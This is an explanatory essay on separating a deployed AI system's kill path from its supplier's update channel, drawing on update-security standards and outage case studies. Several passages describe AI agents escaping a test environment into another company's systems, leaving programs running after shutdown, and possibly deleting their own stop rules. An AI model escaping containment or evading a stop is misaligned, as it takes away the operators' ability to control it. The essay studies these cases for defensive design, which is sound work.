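# Keeping the kill path of a deployed AI system separate from its update channel

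## What a kill path and an update channel are

The company that makes an AI system, its supplier, usually keeps sending it new model weights (the numbers set during training), code, settings, security certificates and permissions after it is installed. The update channel is the route by which these reach the running system. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for what it does, also needs a way to stop it. The kill path is everything between a person's decision to stop the system and the moment it has stopped: the person, the signal, the device or service that acts on the signal, and the confirmation that the stop worked.

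The two routes can easily end up sharing parts. A stop command may travel over the same mobile connection as the updates, pass through the same supplier's server or depend on the same login. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a connection for updates already exists and sending one more kind of message over it takes little extra work. But a single fault, stolen key or decision by the supplier can then disable both the updates and the stop command.

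"Kill switch" is the more familiar term, but it names only the device. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects that the term makes stopping look like a piece of equipment, when a stop also depends on who may order it and on what evidence. In one of his cases, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The definition of a kill path should therefore include the person who uses the device as well as the device itself.

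Confirmation belongs in the kill path because a stop can look complete when it isn't, and without an independent check the operator knows only that the command was sent. Writing about tests of AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions), Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent may leave a program it started still running. A program could even be set to begin a task when the agent's regular signal ceases, so that stopping the agent triggers the task. Lu's remedy is an independent check for running processes, pending tasks and access permissions that are still in force.

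### Two invented examples

A robot fleet and an office agent, both invented, will serve to make the terms concrete.

The robot fleet is 200 delivery robots that one operator runs on a city's pavements. Each robot carries its navigation model on board, and once a week the supplier sends all 200 a new version over the mobile network. Real vehicle makers do this on a larger scale. BMW reports over-the-air (wireless) updates to more than 10 million vehicles, according to *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026).

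The office agent handles email, appointments and invoices for a firm. It uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers and which the firm reaches over the internet. The agent makes five tool calls a second. A tool call is a single request for an action outside the model, such as sending a message or opening a file. If an employee takes one minute to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, the agent makes another 300 calls in that time. The supplier can also replace the hosted model overnight without sending anything to the firm's machines, so the operator cannot see part of this update channel.

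### The four layers of a deployed system

Both systems have four layers: the model, the program that runs it and acts on its outputs, the credentials and tools the program uses, and the machines and power underneath.

A model turns an input into an output and does nothing else. The office agent's model takes in text and produces text. A robot's navigation model takes in camera images and produces a proposed path.

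The program supplies everything else that makes the system an agent. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes a cycle for agents built on language models in which the program takes the user's request, sends it to the model, executes whatever actions the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back so that the model can continue. Engineers call this layer the scaffold or the harness, and they have not settled on one definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it. "Program" covers both here. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), this layer determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

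An update to the program can therefore matter as much as an update to the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that a new version of the harness can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, for example by altering which tools are available or how the cycle ends. Harness code also changes much faster than suppliers retrain models. An operator who checks only whether the model has changed can miss many of the changes that arrive through the update channel.

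The tools are the accounts and services the program uses, and credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give it access to them. The office agent has a mailbox, a calendar and a payment account. A robot has a certificate that identifies it to the fleet's server, access to a map service and perhaps the codes for customers' front doors.

Underneath are processors, motors, batteries and the electricity supply. The office agent's machines belong to at least two firms, because its program runs on a server that the operator rents from a cloud company and its model runs on the supplier's machines. Perez describes this division as typical, and it is one reason why "just unplug it" is poor advice. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* gives another reason, which is that software engineers work hard to remove single points of failure and plan for keeping a service running when someone cuts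 the power to some of its machines. A service designed this way will also keep running if someone unplugs some of those machines to stop it.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent and finds a gap at each. They sort roughly into the four layers as follows, with the two examples filled in.

| Layer | Robot fleet | Office agent | What a stop at this layer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
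| Model | Navigation model on board each robot | Language model on the supplier's servers | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Program | Software that turns a proposed path into motor commands | Software that executes tool calls, on a rented server | The program can start again elsewhere |
| Credentials and tools | Fleet certificate, map service, door codes | Mailbox, calendar, payment account | The program may retry, or reach the same end through another tool |
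| Machines and power | On-board computer, motors, battery | Servers of at least two firms | Records of what happened may be lost; a robot stands wherever it was |

Stopping the system at any layer does not recall a message or a payment that has already gone out. Control is also divided, because the firm with the office agent can shut down its own program and cancel the passwords but cannot switch off the supplier's model, which other customers also use.

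### Why a stop need not pass through the model

A model's output has effects only through the program. Perez gives the example of email. When someone asks a model to send one, the model only outputs a request, and the program that holds the account has to send the email. Output in which a model resists being switched off likewise does nothing until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so an administrator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs.

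A real incident from July 2026 shows how far outside the model a stop can sit. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. Hugging Face had no access to the model and needed none. (What it could protect was its own systems. Shutting down the agents was up to OpenAI.)

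The same incident shows the limit of the argument. A program that executes a harmful output is working as designed, and it may have more access than anyone intended. If the office agent's credentials include the administrator's account for its own server, the model's output could make the program delete the rule that is supposed to stop the agent. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. For the operator, this means checking that none of the agent's credentials are also on the list of things the kill path depends on.

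Some research uses the same words for something else. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), an external "kill switch" is text or other material placed in web pages or tool results and intended to make the agent halt when it reads it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into an agent's context in the middle of a task and records the agent's response. Such work measures corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist, evade or manipulate its own correction or shutdown. Theorists have found corrigibility hard to guarantee. It is useful because a cooperative agent is easier to stop cleanly, but an agent's score on such a test doesn't show whether the operator can cut off the payment account.

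### Stopping safely, and failing together

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A safe state is one in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. A robot that stops across a tram line is not in a safe state, though it probably would be at the edge of the pavement. For the office agent, a safe state might mean that no payment is half finished and that an employee has taken over the mailbox. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define one. That leaves the definition to the people who build and run each system.

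Engineers call a system fail-safe when loss of power, signal or permission leads to the safe state. In chemical plants, for example, a lost signal commonly moves the process towards that state without anyone having to act. A lease applies this idea to a system's permission to run, which expires unless someone renews it. Perez describes proposals to build leases into AI processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. The processors would then stop by default instead of continuing to run. A lease is not automatically fail-safe, because stopping can itself be dangerous. If each delivery robot held a ten-second lease that arrived over the mobile network, an outage would halt the whole fleet within ten seconds, leaving some robots in the middle of a road.

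Ending updates is different from stopping the system. Withdrawal means ending or reversing the flow of updates, permissions or hosted service while the system is in use. For instance, in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all customers after a US export-control directive. An office agent that depended on one of them would have lost its model at a time its operator had not chosen. The robots, with their model on board, would at first keep driving with last week's version. Rollback means replacing the installed version with an earlier one. It is often the right repair, but it is delivered through the update channel, so it cannot be relied on to stop the system when that channel has failed.

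A common-cause failure is one event that disables two protections people had counted as independent. Something close to it happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by the company's bot-detection system, and the oversized file spread across the network. The software had a limit below the new size and failed, according to the longer extract in Willison (2025). The trade outlet Converge Digest reports that the fault also hit logins to the dashboard, where customers control the service. A customer who wanted to take a website off Cloudflare's network that morning may well have been unable to log in to do it. Cloudflare could still distribute files, and a rollback restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble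 began.

### The case for a second path, and the case against

The case for separation is that an update may introduce the fault that makes a stop necessary, and that whoever controls the update channel could also control the stop if the two were not separate. Suppose one weekly update makes the delivery robots misjudge kerbs and also accidentally breaks the code that receives the stop command. The operator then has 200 faulty robots and no way to halt them remotely. An attacker could produce the same result on purpose. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in a legitimate update of SolarWinds' Orion software. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) cites this case to show that even officially signed updates can carry changes made at the source. The signature on such an update is genuine, so checking it does not reveal the change. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication*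 (2025) concludes that a connected car needs redundant protections that keep it safe even if an update fails or is compromised.

A second path, however, costs money, can be misused and needs its own maintenance. After its outages, Cloudflare spent a little over two quarters on intensive engineering to make configuration changes safer, limit the reach of failures and revise its "break glass" procedures, the emergency routes for when the normal ones are down. As for misuse, Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also target a separate stop. The Triton malware, which investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. A stop that nobody uses for years can break without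 anyone noticing, so it needs proof tests, planned trials that reveal faults which would otherwise show only in an emergency.

These costs are heavier for some systems than for others. The firm with the office agent can probably add a separate stop cheaply by letting an administrator cancel the agent's passwords from an account the agent cannot reach. The robot fleet may need extra hardware on each of 200 machines, which someone has to buy, inspect and protect from pranksters. Both operators will still have to show that their arrangement is good enough. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

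## Tracing what the system gets through its update channel

An operator first needs a list of everything that arrives through the update channel to judge whether the kill path is independent of it. To make the list, the operator traces each delivery from the supplier to the running machine and notes who could halt or alter it on the way. The robot fleet's weekly navigation model is a good one to start with because it arrives on a schedule and on a machine the operator can inspect.

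### One update, from build to rollback

Suppose the supplier has retrained the model to judge kerbs better. Its engineers build a package containing the new weights and the matching code and settings, then test it in simulation and on a few of their own robots. If the package passes, they compute its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the package, and sign the hash with a private key. Each robot holds the matching public key, so it can check the signature. The supplier then publishes the package by putting it on a server where the robots can download it.

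In a staged release, the supplier sends the package to a few robots first. It might start with 4 of the 200, wait a day, send it to 40 and then to the rest. During each wait it runs health checks, which compare restarts, failed deliveries and emergency braking on the updated robots with those on the others. If the results look bad, the supplier orders a rollback over the same mobile connection. Some devices keep the previous version in spare storage and can return to it without a download, but the software that makes the switch also came through the update channel.

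A staged release catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault has a daily probability *p* of appearing on each robot, and the robots fail independently, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* robots in *d* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nd*). With *p* at 1%, four robots have about a 4% chance of revealing the fault in a day and a 25% chance in a week, while all 200 robots have an 87% chance in a day. A fault this rare will therefore probably pass the first stage and appear after the full release.

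Health checks can miss a broken stop command, because the code that receives it runs only when someone orders a stop. An easy remedy is to order a stop on each of the first four robots before the other 196 get the package.

### How a robot decides which update to accept

If the supplier signs updates with a single key, anyone who steals it can make all 200 robots install any software. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification meant to prevent this. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update Linux software.

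TUF divides signing among four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes. Each role signs a small file of metadata, which is information about the updates:

- Root lists the keys that a device should accept for every role, and how many of them must sign.
- Targets lists the hash and size of each update.
- Snapshot lists the current versions of the targets files, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
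- Timestamp gives the hash of the current snapshot file.

A robot checking for an update downloads the timestamp file first. If the snapshot hash in it matches the snapshot the robot already has, there is nothing new. Otherwise the robot downloads the new snapshot, then the targets file it refers to, and finally the package, whose hash and size must match the targets file. The whole chain depends on root keys that the supplier put on the robot before delivery.

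The supplier should keep the private root keys offline, and can require several signatures, for example from three keys out of five, so that stealing two is not enough. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it at short intervals, but a thief who has only that key cannot make a robot install the thief's own package. According to the specification, if someone steals enough root keys to reach the threshold, the keys should be replaced "out-of-band", meaning outside the normal update channel, but safe recovery at that point is nearly impossible.

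Every metadata file has an expiry date. Without one, an attacker who controlled the connection could keep sending the robots last month's files. The signatures would be valid, and the robots would keep running a version with a known flaw. TUF calls this an indefinite freeze attack. Because the timestamp file expires soon after signing, a robot can detect that it has stopped receiving fresh information. The Update Framework's *Security* states the general principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

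Only the metadata expires, so the installed package can keep running. TUF requires the device to detect that it cannot update, but leaves the response to whoever builds the update system. The supplier might program the robot to send a warning or to park. If it parks, the robot can operate only while the supplier keeps renewing the timestamp file, and a failure of the supplier's signing server could halt the fleet. The operator has to ask the supplier which response it chose.

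TUF also makes devices reject files older than those they have already seen, because an attacker might offer an old version with a known weakness. A supplier with a good reason to roll back must therefore sign new metadata for the older package, which requires working keys as well as a working connection.

### What Uptane changes for vehicles

A vehicle update has to specify which of the vehicle's many small computers installs which package. Uptane, a standard for updating ground vehicles, uses the same four roles but requires two repositories. The Image repository holds the packages and their signed metadata, and people control it and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automated, looks up a vehicle in a private database and signs instructions for that vehicle.

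In the basic arrangement, a vehicle installs a package only after both repositories have signed for it. The Director signs on demand, so its keys are more exposed than keys kept offline. An attacker who took over the Director could choose among genuine packages but could not add a new one. Uptane recommends giving each package a release counter and a list of compatible hardware, which would limit the attacker's choice.

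Inside the vehicle, a Primary computer downloads and checks updates and passes them to the Secondary computers. A Secondary with little memory may perform only a partial check. In a delivery robot, the computer with the mobile connection would be the Primary and the motor controllers would probably be Secondaries. The motor controllers would then receive updates through the Primary, which an operator could easily overlook because they have no antenna. If a motor controller also cuts the motors on a stop command, the supplier can replace the software that performs the stop.

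Uptane also requires a secure source of time, because a computer with the wrong clock cannot tell whether metadata has expired. A robot whose clock ran a month ahead would reject metadata that is still valid. The time signal therefore belongs in the inventory, although few people would think of it as an update.

Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the supplier's build system. Like TUF, it establishes that a package is authentic and current. Testing and staged release are needed to check whether the robot still brakes after installing the package.

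### A genuine file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software whose main program, the sensor, runs on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), AI models ship with new versions of the sensor, while rules for recognising new kinds of attack arrive separately in "channel files". The company classes these files as configuration data, not code.

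In February 2024 a new sensor version introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch, partly because the test rules and the first real ones had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The program that validated new rules also checked them as if the code supplied 21 values.

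On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific condition in field 21, which made its sensor try to read past the end of a list of values. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows as well. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, under 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

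CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file quickly. That protected computers which had not yet received it, but did little for those which had. The sensor's driver loads early when a computer starts, and the affected machines went into what TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes as reboot loops. A computer that keeps crashing cannot reliably download a corrected file. Staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each one unless they could automate it, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the share of Windows sensors back online at more than 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the failure. (The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.)

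A staged release would very probably have limited the damage. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, so *p* in the formula above was close to 1 and a handful of computers would have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages, with a waiting period at each stage and rollback if problems appear. It also gave customers more control over where and when the files arrive.

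If the same thing happened to the robot fleet, the driving software would crash at every start and someone would have to visit each robot. Repairing 200 robots at half an hour each would take 100 hours of work. A stop command that relied on the driving software would not work on a robot until it was repaired. The robots might already be standing still, but possibly on a tram line, and nobody could confirm remotely that their motors were off.

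### What an AI system receives besides weights

A small file of matching rules, delivered separately, caused the CrowdStrike failure. The AI models in the company's sensor were not at fault. AI systems also depend on many small items, and the office agent has most of them.

A system prompt is text that the program puts before each request to tell the model its job and limits. If the program stores its own copy, the agent can work from an old prompt indefinitely. If the program fetches the prompt from a server at the start of each task, a lost connection doesn't affect the agent until the next task. The program may then not start that task or, if its developers were careless, may start it without any instructions.

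Safety classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. If a classifier becomes unavailable, the program may block everything it cannot screen, which stops the agent at the next request, or it may let everything through, which leaves the agent running without protection, perhaps without anyone noticing. The outcome depends on how the developers wrote the program. A classifier that is available but out of date gets worse slowly as people find ways around it.

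Tool definitions list the model's tools, what each does and what inputs each needs. They go out of date when the service behind a tool changes. If the calendar company renames a required field, the agent's bookings will fail from that day until a new definition arrives, while its email will keep working.

A certificate usually proves a machine's identity until a fixed date. A missed renewal has no visible effect before that date, after which the other side should refuse new connections. Some credentials last until an administrator cancels them, while access tokens have to be renewed by the program, often about every hour. If a token renewal fails, the office agent could lose access to its mailbox within the hour even though its model still works.

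Losing the hosted model would take effect fastest, because every request needs the supplier's servers. For anything else on the list, the operator can estimate how long a loss would take to have an effect by checking whether the machine has its own copy and whether that copy expires. The delivery robots' on-board navigation weights don't expire, so a loss of updates would show only gradually, as the streets changed.

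### The Oslo bus test

A supplier's documents may not list every connection. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and surrounding Akershus, checked for itself by taking two electric buses into a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. A photograph published by Newsday shows the Yutong bus during the test at Sandvika on 14 August 2025. Ruter published the results on 28 October, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*.

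Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a test of whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether anyone could affect them remotely. It reports that the cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could, and its manufacturer had direct access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. This access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

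An electric bus needs its battery to move, and software controls when the battery supplies power. Anyone who can replace or reconfigure that software can probably keep the bus from moving, on purpose or by mistake, even without a hidden stop command. Ruter said the bus could not be driven remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Ruter's findings describe the access but don't include a demonstration of someone using it to stop a bus.

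Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's communications unit had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said it sent updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affected only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

Part of this denial is compatible with Ruter's finding, since a bus can lose power even if nobody can reach its steering or brakes. The claim about what the updates affect is harder to reconcile with access to the battery and power controls, unless Yutong was describing how it uses the connection and Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. Ruter's account seems more useful for planning, because Yutong's current practice would not bind an attacker or a future owner of the company. *Vehicles with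 OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that a British inquiry agreed in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible, though the inquiry had no evidence of sabotage.

The problem is not limited to one country's buses. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also receives updates over the air. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* attributes the risk to the technology that connects modern buses to the internet, and announces tests on more vehicles in 2026.

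Ruter could easily isolate the Yutong bus because its systems were not closely integrated and only one route led from outside to its critical functions. Ruter began developing firewalls to keep control local, and it arranged to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It also set stricter security requirements for future purchases. It warned that buses would become harder to secure as driver assistance and automation tied their systems together, which suggests that a delivery robot would be harder to secure than a bus.

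Delaying updates gives the operator a chance to check them outside the supplier's control, but it also delays urgent security fixes. Cutting the connection has drawbacks too, although the bus can still run. Pelican, Yutong's UK dealer, told routeone that an operator could remove the SIM card and that a bus it had tested this way ran normally. But Helsinki's transport authority told MTV Uutiset (*Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*) that a disconnected bus loses remote diagnostics and that warranty repairs may suffer. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that the presence or absence of a SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland worked on the Oslo test project.

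Singapore allows updates to its public electric buses only over a cable at the depot, after the transport authority approves them. But the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026) calls over-the-air updates necessary for repairing vulnerabilities promptly, and the authority is studying how to introduce them safely.

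Other buyers were still responding to the Oslo test a year later. In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry proposed security guidance for public bus purchases and an exception to the zero-emission requirement where security calls for it (Tu.no, *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, 2026). The consultation runs until 19 November. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, also plans to tighten its security (Hemmer-Hansen, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, 2026).

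If the operator's remote stop command passes through the supplier's server, a firewall like Ruter's that blocks the supplier will also block the stop command. The operator needs to find out whether the command takes this route before installing the firewall.

### An inventory for the robot fleet

The inventory below applies the same reasoning to the 200 delivery robots. An item can stop a robot without being a stop command, such as a settings file that sets the top speed to zero. For each item, the operator should consider what happens if it never arrives again and what the worst possible version of it could do.

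The entries assume a plausible design, and a real fleet will differ. The supplier can fill in the senders and keys. To find the effects of loss, the operator should also disconnect a robot in a closed yard and watch what happens, ideally with its clock set forward past the next expiry date. The last row is the operator's own stop command, which in this design depends on several of the rows above it.

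| Item | Sender | Signing key | Effect of loss | Could it stop the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation model | Supplier | Supplier's targets keys | None at first; more errors over months as streets change | Yes, if a faulty version proposes no usable path |
| Driving software | Supplier | Supplier's targets keys | None at first; known flaws remain | Yes, by crashing or refusing to drive |
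| Settings, such as top speed and permitted area | Supplier, partly at the operator's request | Often the supplier's targets keys; check for unsigned files | Old settings remain in force | Yes, with a top speed of zero |
| Motor-controller software | Component maker, through the supplier | Component maker's key, which the supplier's targets role authorises | None at first | Yes, directly |
| Pedestrian detector, the robot's safety classifier | Supplier | Supplier's targets keys | None while the on-board copy works | Yes, if the driving software requires it |
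| Update metadata | Supplier's automated server | Online timestamp key | No new updates once the current file expires, perhaps within a day | Only if the supplier programmed the robot to park on expiry |
| Fleet certificate | Supplier's certificate service | Certificate service's key | Sudden, on the expiry date: no new connections to the fleet server | Yes, if the robot parks when it cannot connect |
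| Time signal | Outside time service | Time service's key, if it has one | Clock drifts over weeks; expiry checks become unreliable | Indirectly, by making valid certificates appear expired |
| Map data | Map company | Map company's key | Stored maps last for days or weeks | Yes, if a new map marks every street as closed |
| Door codes | Operator | Usually none; the encrypted connection protects them | Deliveries fail at the next door whose code has changed | No, though the robot may wait outside |
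| Mobile connection | Network company | Secret key on the SIM card | Immediate loss of all remote contact | Yes, if the robot parks when it loses contact |
| Operator's stop command | Operator, through the supplier's server | Supplier's server key | Immediate: no remote stop | Yes, while the mobile connection, server, certificate and driving software all work |

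## Working out what happens when updates are withdrawn

The inventory treats each item separately, but a supplier that goes bankrupt or receives a government order may stop delivering everything on the same day. The effect depends on how the system gets what it needs. If it only loses its updates, the installed version keeps running. If it relies on a hosted model and the supplier cuts off access, it fails at its next request. If it depends on a certificate or lease, it stops later, at an expiry time set in advance. The supplier may also roll back the installed version while the system is running, which changes its behavior without necessarily stopping it.

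All four have happened. The documented cases show an operator what to prepare for and help determine whether withdrawing updates could serve as a kill path.

### When updates cease and the system runs on

If the robot fleet's supplier stops sending updates, all 200 robots will still be operating the next morning. Some systems run without updates by design, such as a model on classified networks that Anthropic has described as static. The robots would gradually become less secure, because people keep finding flaws in software, and attackers can use a published flaw against every robot that hasn't been fixed. They would also become less accurate as new kerbs, roadworks and vehicles made the streets less like those in the training data.

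Researchers call this change in the surroundings drift. They have measured its effects mostly on text, code and financial records, so their results are a better guide to the pattern of decline than to how fast a robot would get worse. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one that received monthly updates, and the gap between them widens over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models' prediction errors grew with the number of years between their training text and their test text. The errors grew more when the training text was the older of the two, as it always is for a system without updates.

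Updates prevent only part of this loss. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks fraud detectors over four successive periods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector catches most frauds with few false alarms. Without retraining, a detector's score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the fourth. The best retrained detector scored 0.22 in the fourth period, so retraining recovered about 0.02 of the 0.07 lost. Some of the fall may have occurred because fraud became rarer during the study, which makes it harder to detect without false alarms.

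*Drift Happens* (2026) suggests that a very accurate model does not necessarily stay accurate for longer. The features that made models accurate on data from their own training period were the first to fail as the data changed. Models that used a pretrained encoder (a component that turns inputs into numbers, trained beforehand on other data and then left unchanged) were less accurate at first but declined more steadily.

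For the office agent, the surroundings include other companies' software. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests how well language models write code that uses software libraries, and it separates functions that stay the same between library versions from functions that change. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the functions that change. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but from one library version to the next their scores fell by about the same amounts as the smaller models' scores. A larger model would therefore perform better at first, but its owner shouldn't expect it to go out of date more slowly.

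The measured decline also depends on the test. *Test of Time* (2025) used two kinds of question made from the same scientific papers. The tested models did about as well with papers published after their training as with earlier ones when a language model had written the questions, but most did worse with the later papers on fill-in-the-gap questions taken directly from the text. A supplier's published benchmark could likewise show no decline while the system gets worse at the operator's task.

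The robot operator would do better to test the fleet on its own recent data, perhaps a few hundred photographs of kerbs taken that month, and to decide beforehand at what error rate it will take the robots off the streets. Someone has to make that decision, because the robots keep running after updates end. A supplier that ended updates to stop a dangerous fleet would leave it running with the same fault and give up the means of repairing it.

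### When the supplier cuts off a hosted model

A hosted model can become unavailable in an evening. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

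On Friday 12 June at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., Axios reports.

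The order formally took effect immediately, but the stop came more than four and a half hours after the written directive and about nine hours after the telephone call. Dispute probably took up much of that time, since Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. That time still counts towards the kill path's delay, because the kill path includes the people who decide whether to stop the system.

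Customers had no such delay, and some may not have known at first why their systems had failed. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of the incident record, dates Netlify's first notice of failing requests to 08:25 UTC on 13 June, more than six hours after users lost access. Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, although Fable 5 was still unavailable. IsDown, another monitoring site, lists *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) as "Minor". An operator whose alarms depend on such notices might learn late that its model is unavailable, or dismiss the news as a small fault.

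Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Customers' contracts gave them little protection. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have protected a British customer either, because the supplier can shut the service down from abroad.

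Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Fortune (2026) reported that the approval letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to the company's own services the next day, and to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Firms could therefore have got the model back at different times, depending on where they bought it.

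The restored service was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A withdrawn service that returns is in effect an update, and the operator should test it like one before restoring the agent's permissions. Perez observes that this restoration happened in stages and was conditional on evidence, two things that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

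The suspension might not have stopped the office agent if it had been using Fable 5. The agent's next request to the model would have failed, but Anthropic's other models kept working. A developer who wants a reliable service may well program the agent to switch to a second model when the first one fails, in which case it would have carried on within seconds. Without a second model, the agent could not have decided on any new action, but the program would still have had its passwords, and any payment already scheduled at the bank would have gone out.

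A supplier that withdraws a model affects every customer, so withdrawal is far too broad a response to one firm's misbehaving agent. The firm can instead cancel its own access key, provided the account it uses for this still works during the emergency. Cancelling the key would not affect the robots' on-board model, and Mondaq notes that shutting down local devices remotely is harder, because it requires a route into each device that the user has not disabled.

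### When a certificate expires

The mobile network O2 lost its data services across the UK at 04:30 on 6 December 2018, when a certificate expired. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the communications regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to software from the equipment maker Ericsson that tracked users' connections as they moved around. Ericsson's developers had hardcoded the certificate, meaning they had written it into the software itself. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and customers of other companies that used its network.

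Before the outage, nobody had told O2 that the hardcoded certificate might be a risk. Its incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but the cause was so unusual that finding a fix took around 12 hours. O2 then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network. Although O2's tests had missed the certificate, Ofcom considered its testing robust and found that the company had not breached its duties. Ofcom now expects network companies to ask their suppliers for specific assurances about how they manage certificates.

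Nine minutes after O2's failure, the same software failed in Japan. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that all of the company's Ericsson packet switches, the machines that route mobile data, malfunctioned in both Tokyo and Osaka. Ericsson told SoftBank that carriers in 11 countries had the same failure at the same time. A fire or a power cut would probably have hit only one of SoftBank's two centres, but both contained the same certificate with the same expiry date. The software had run for nine months without any warning of this common-cause failure.

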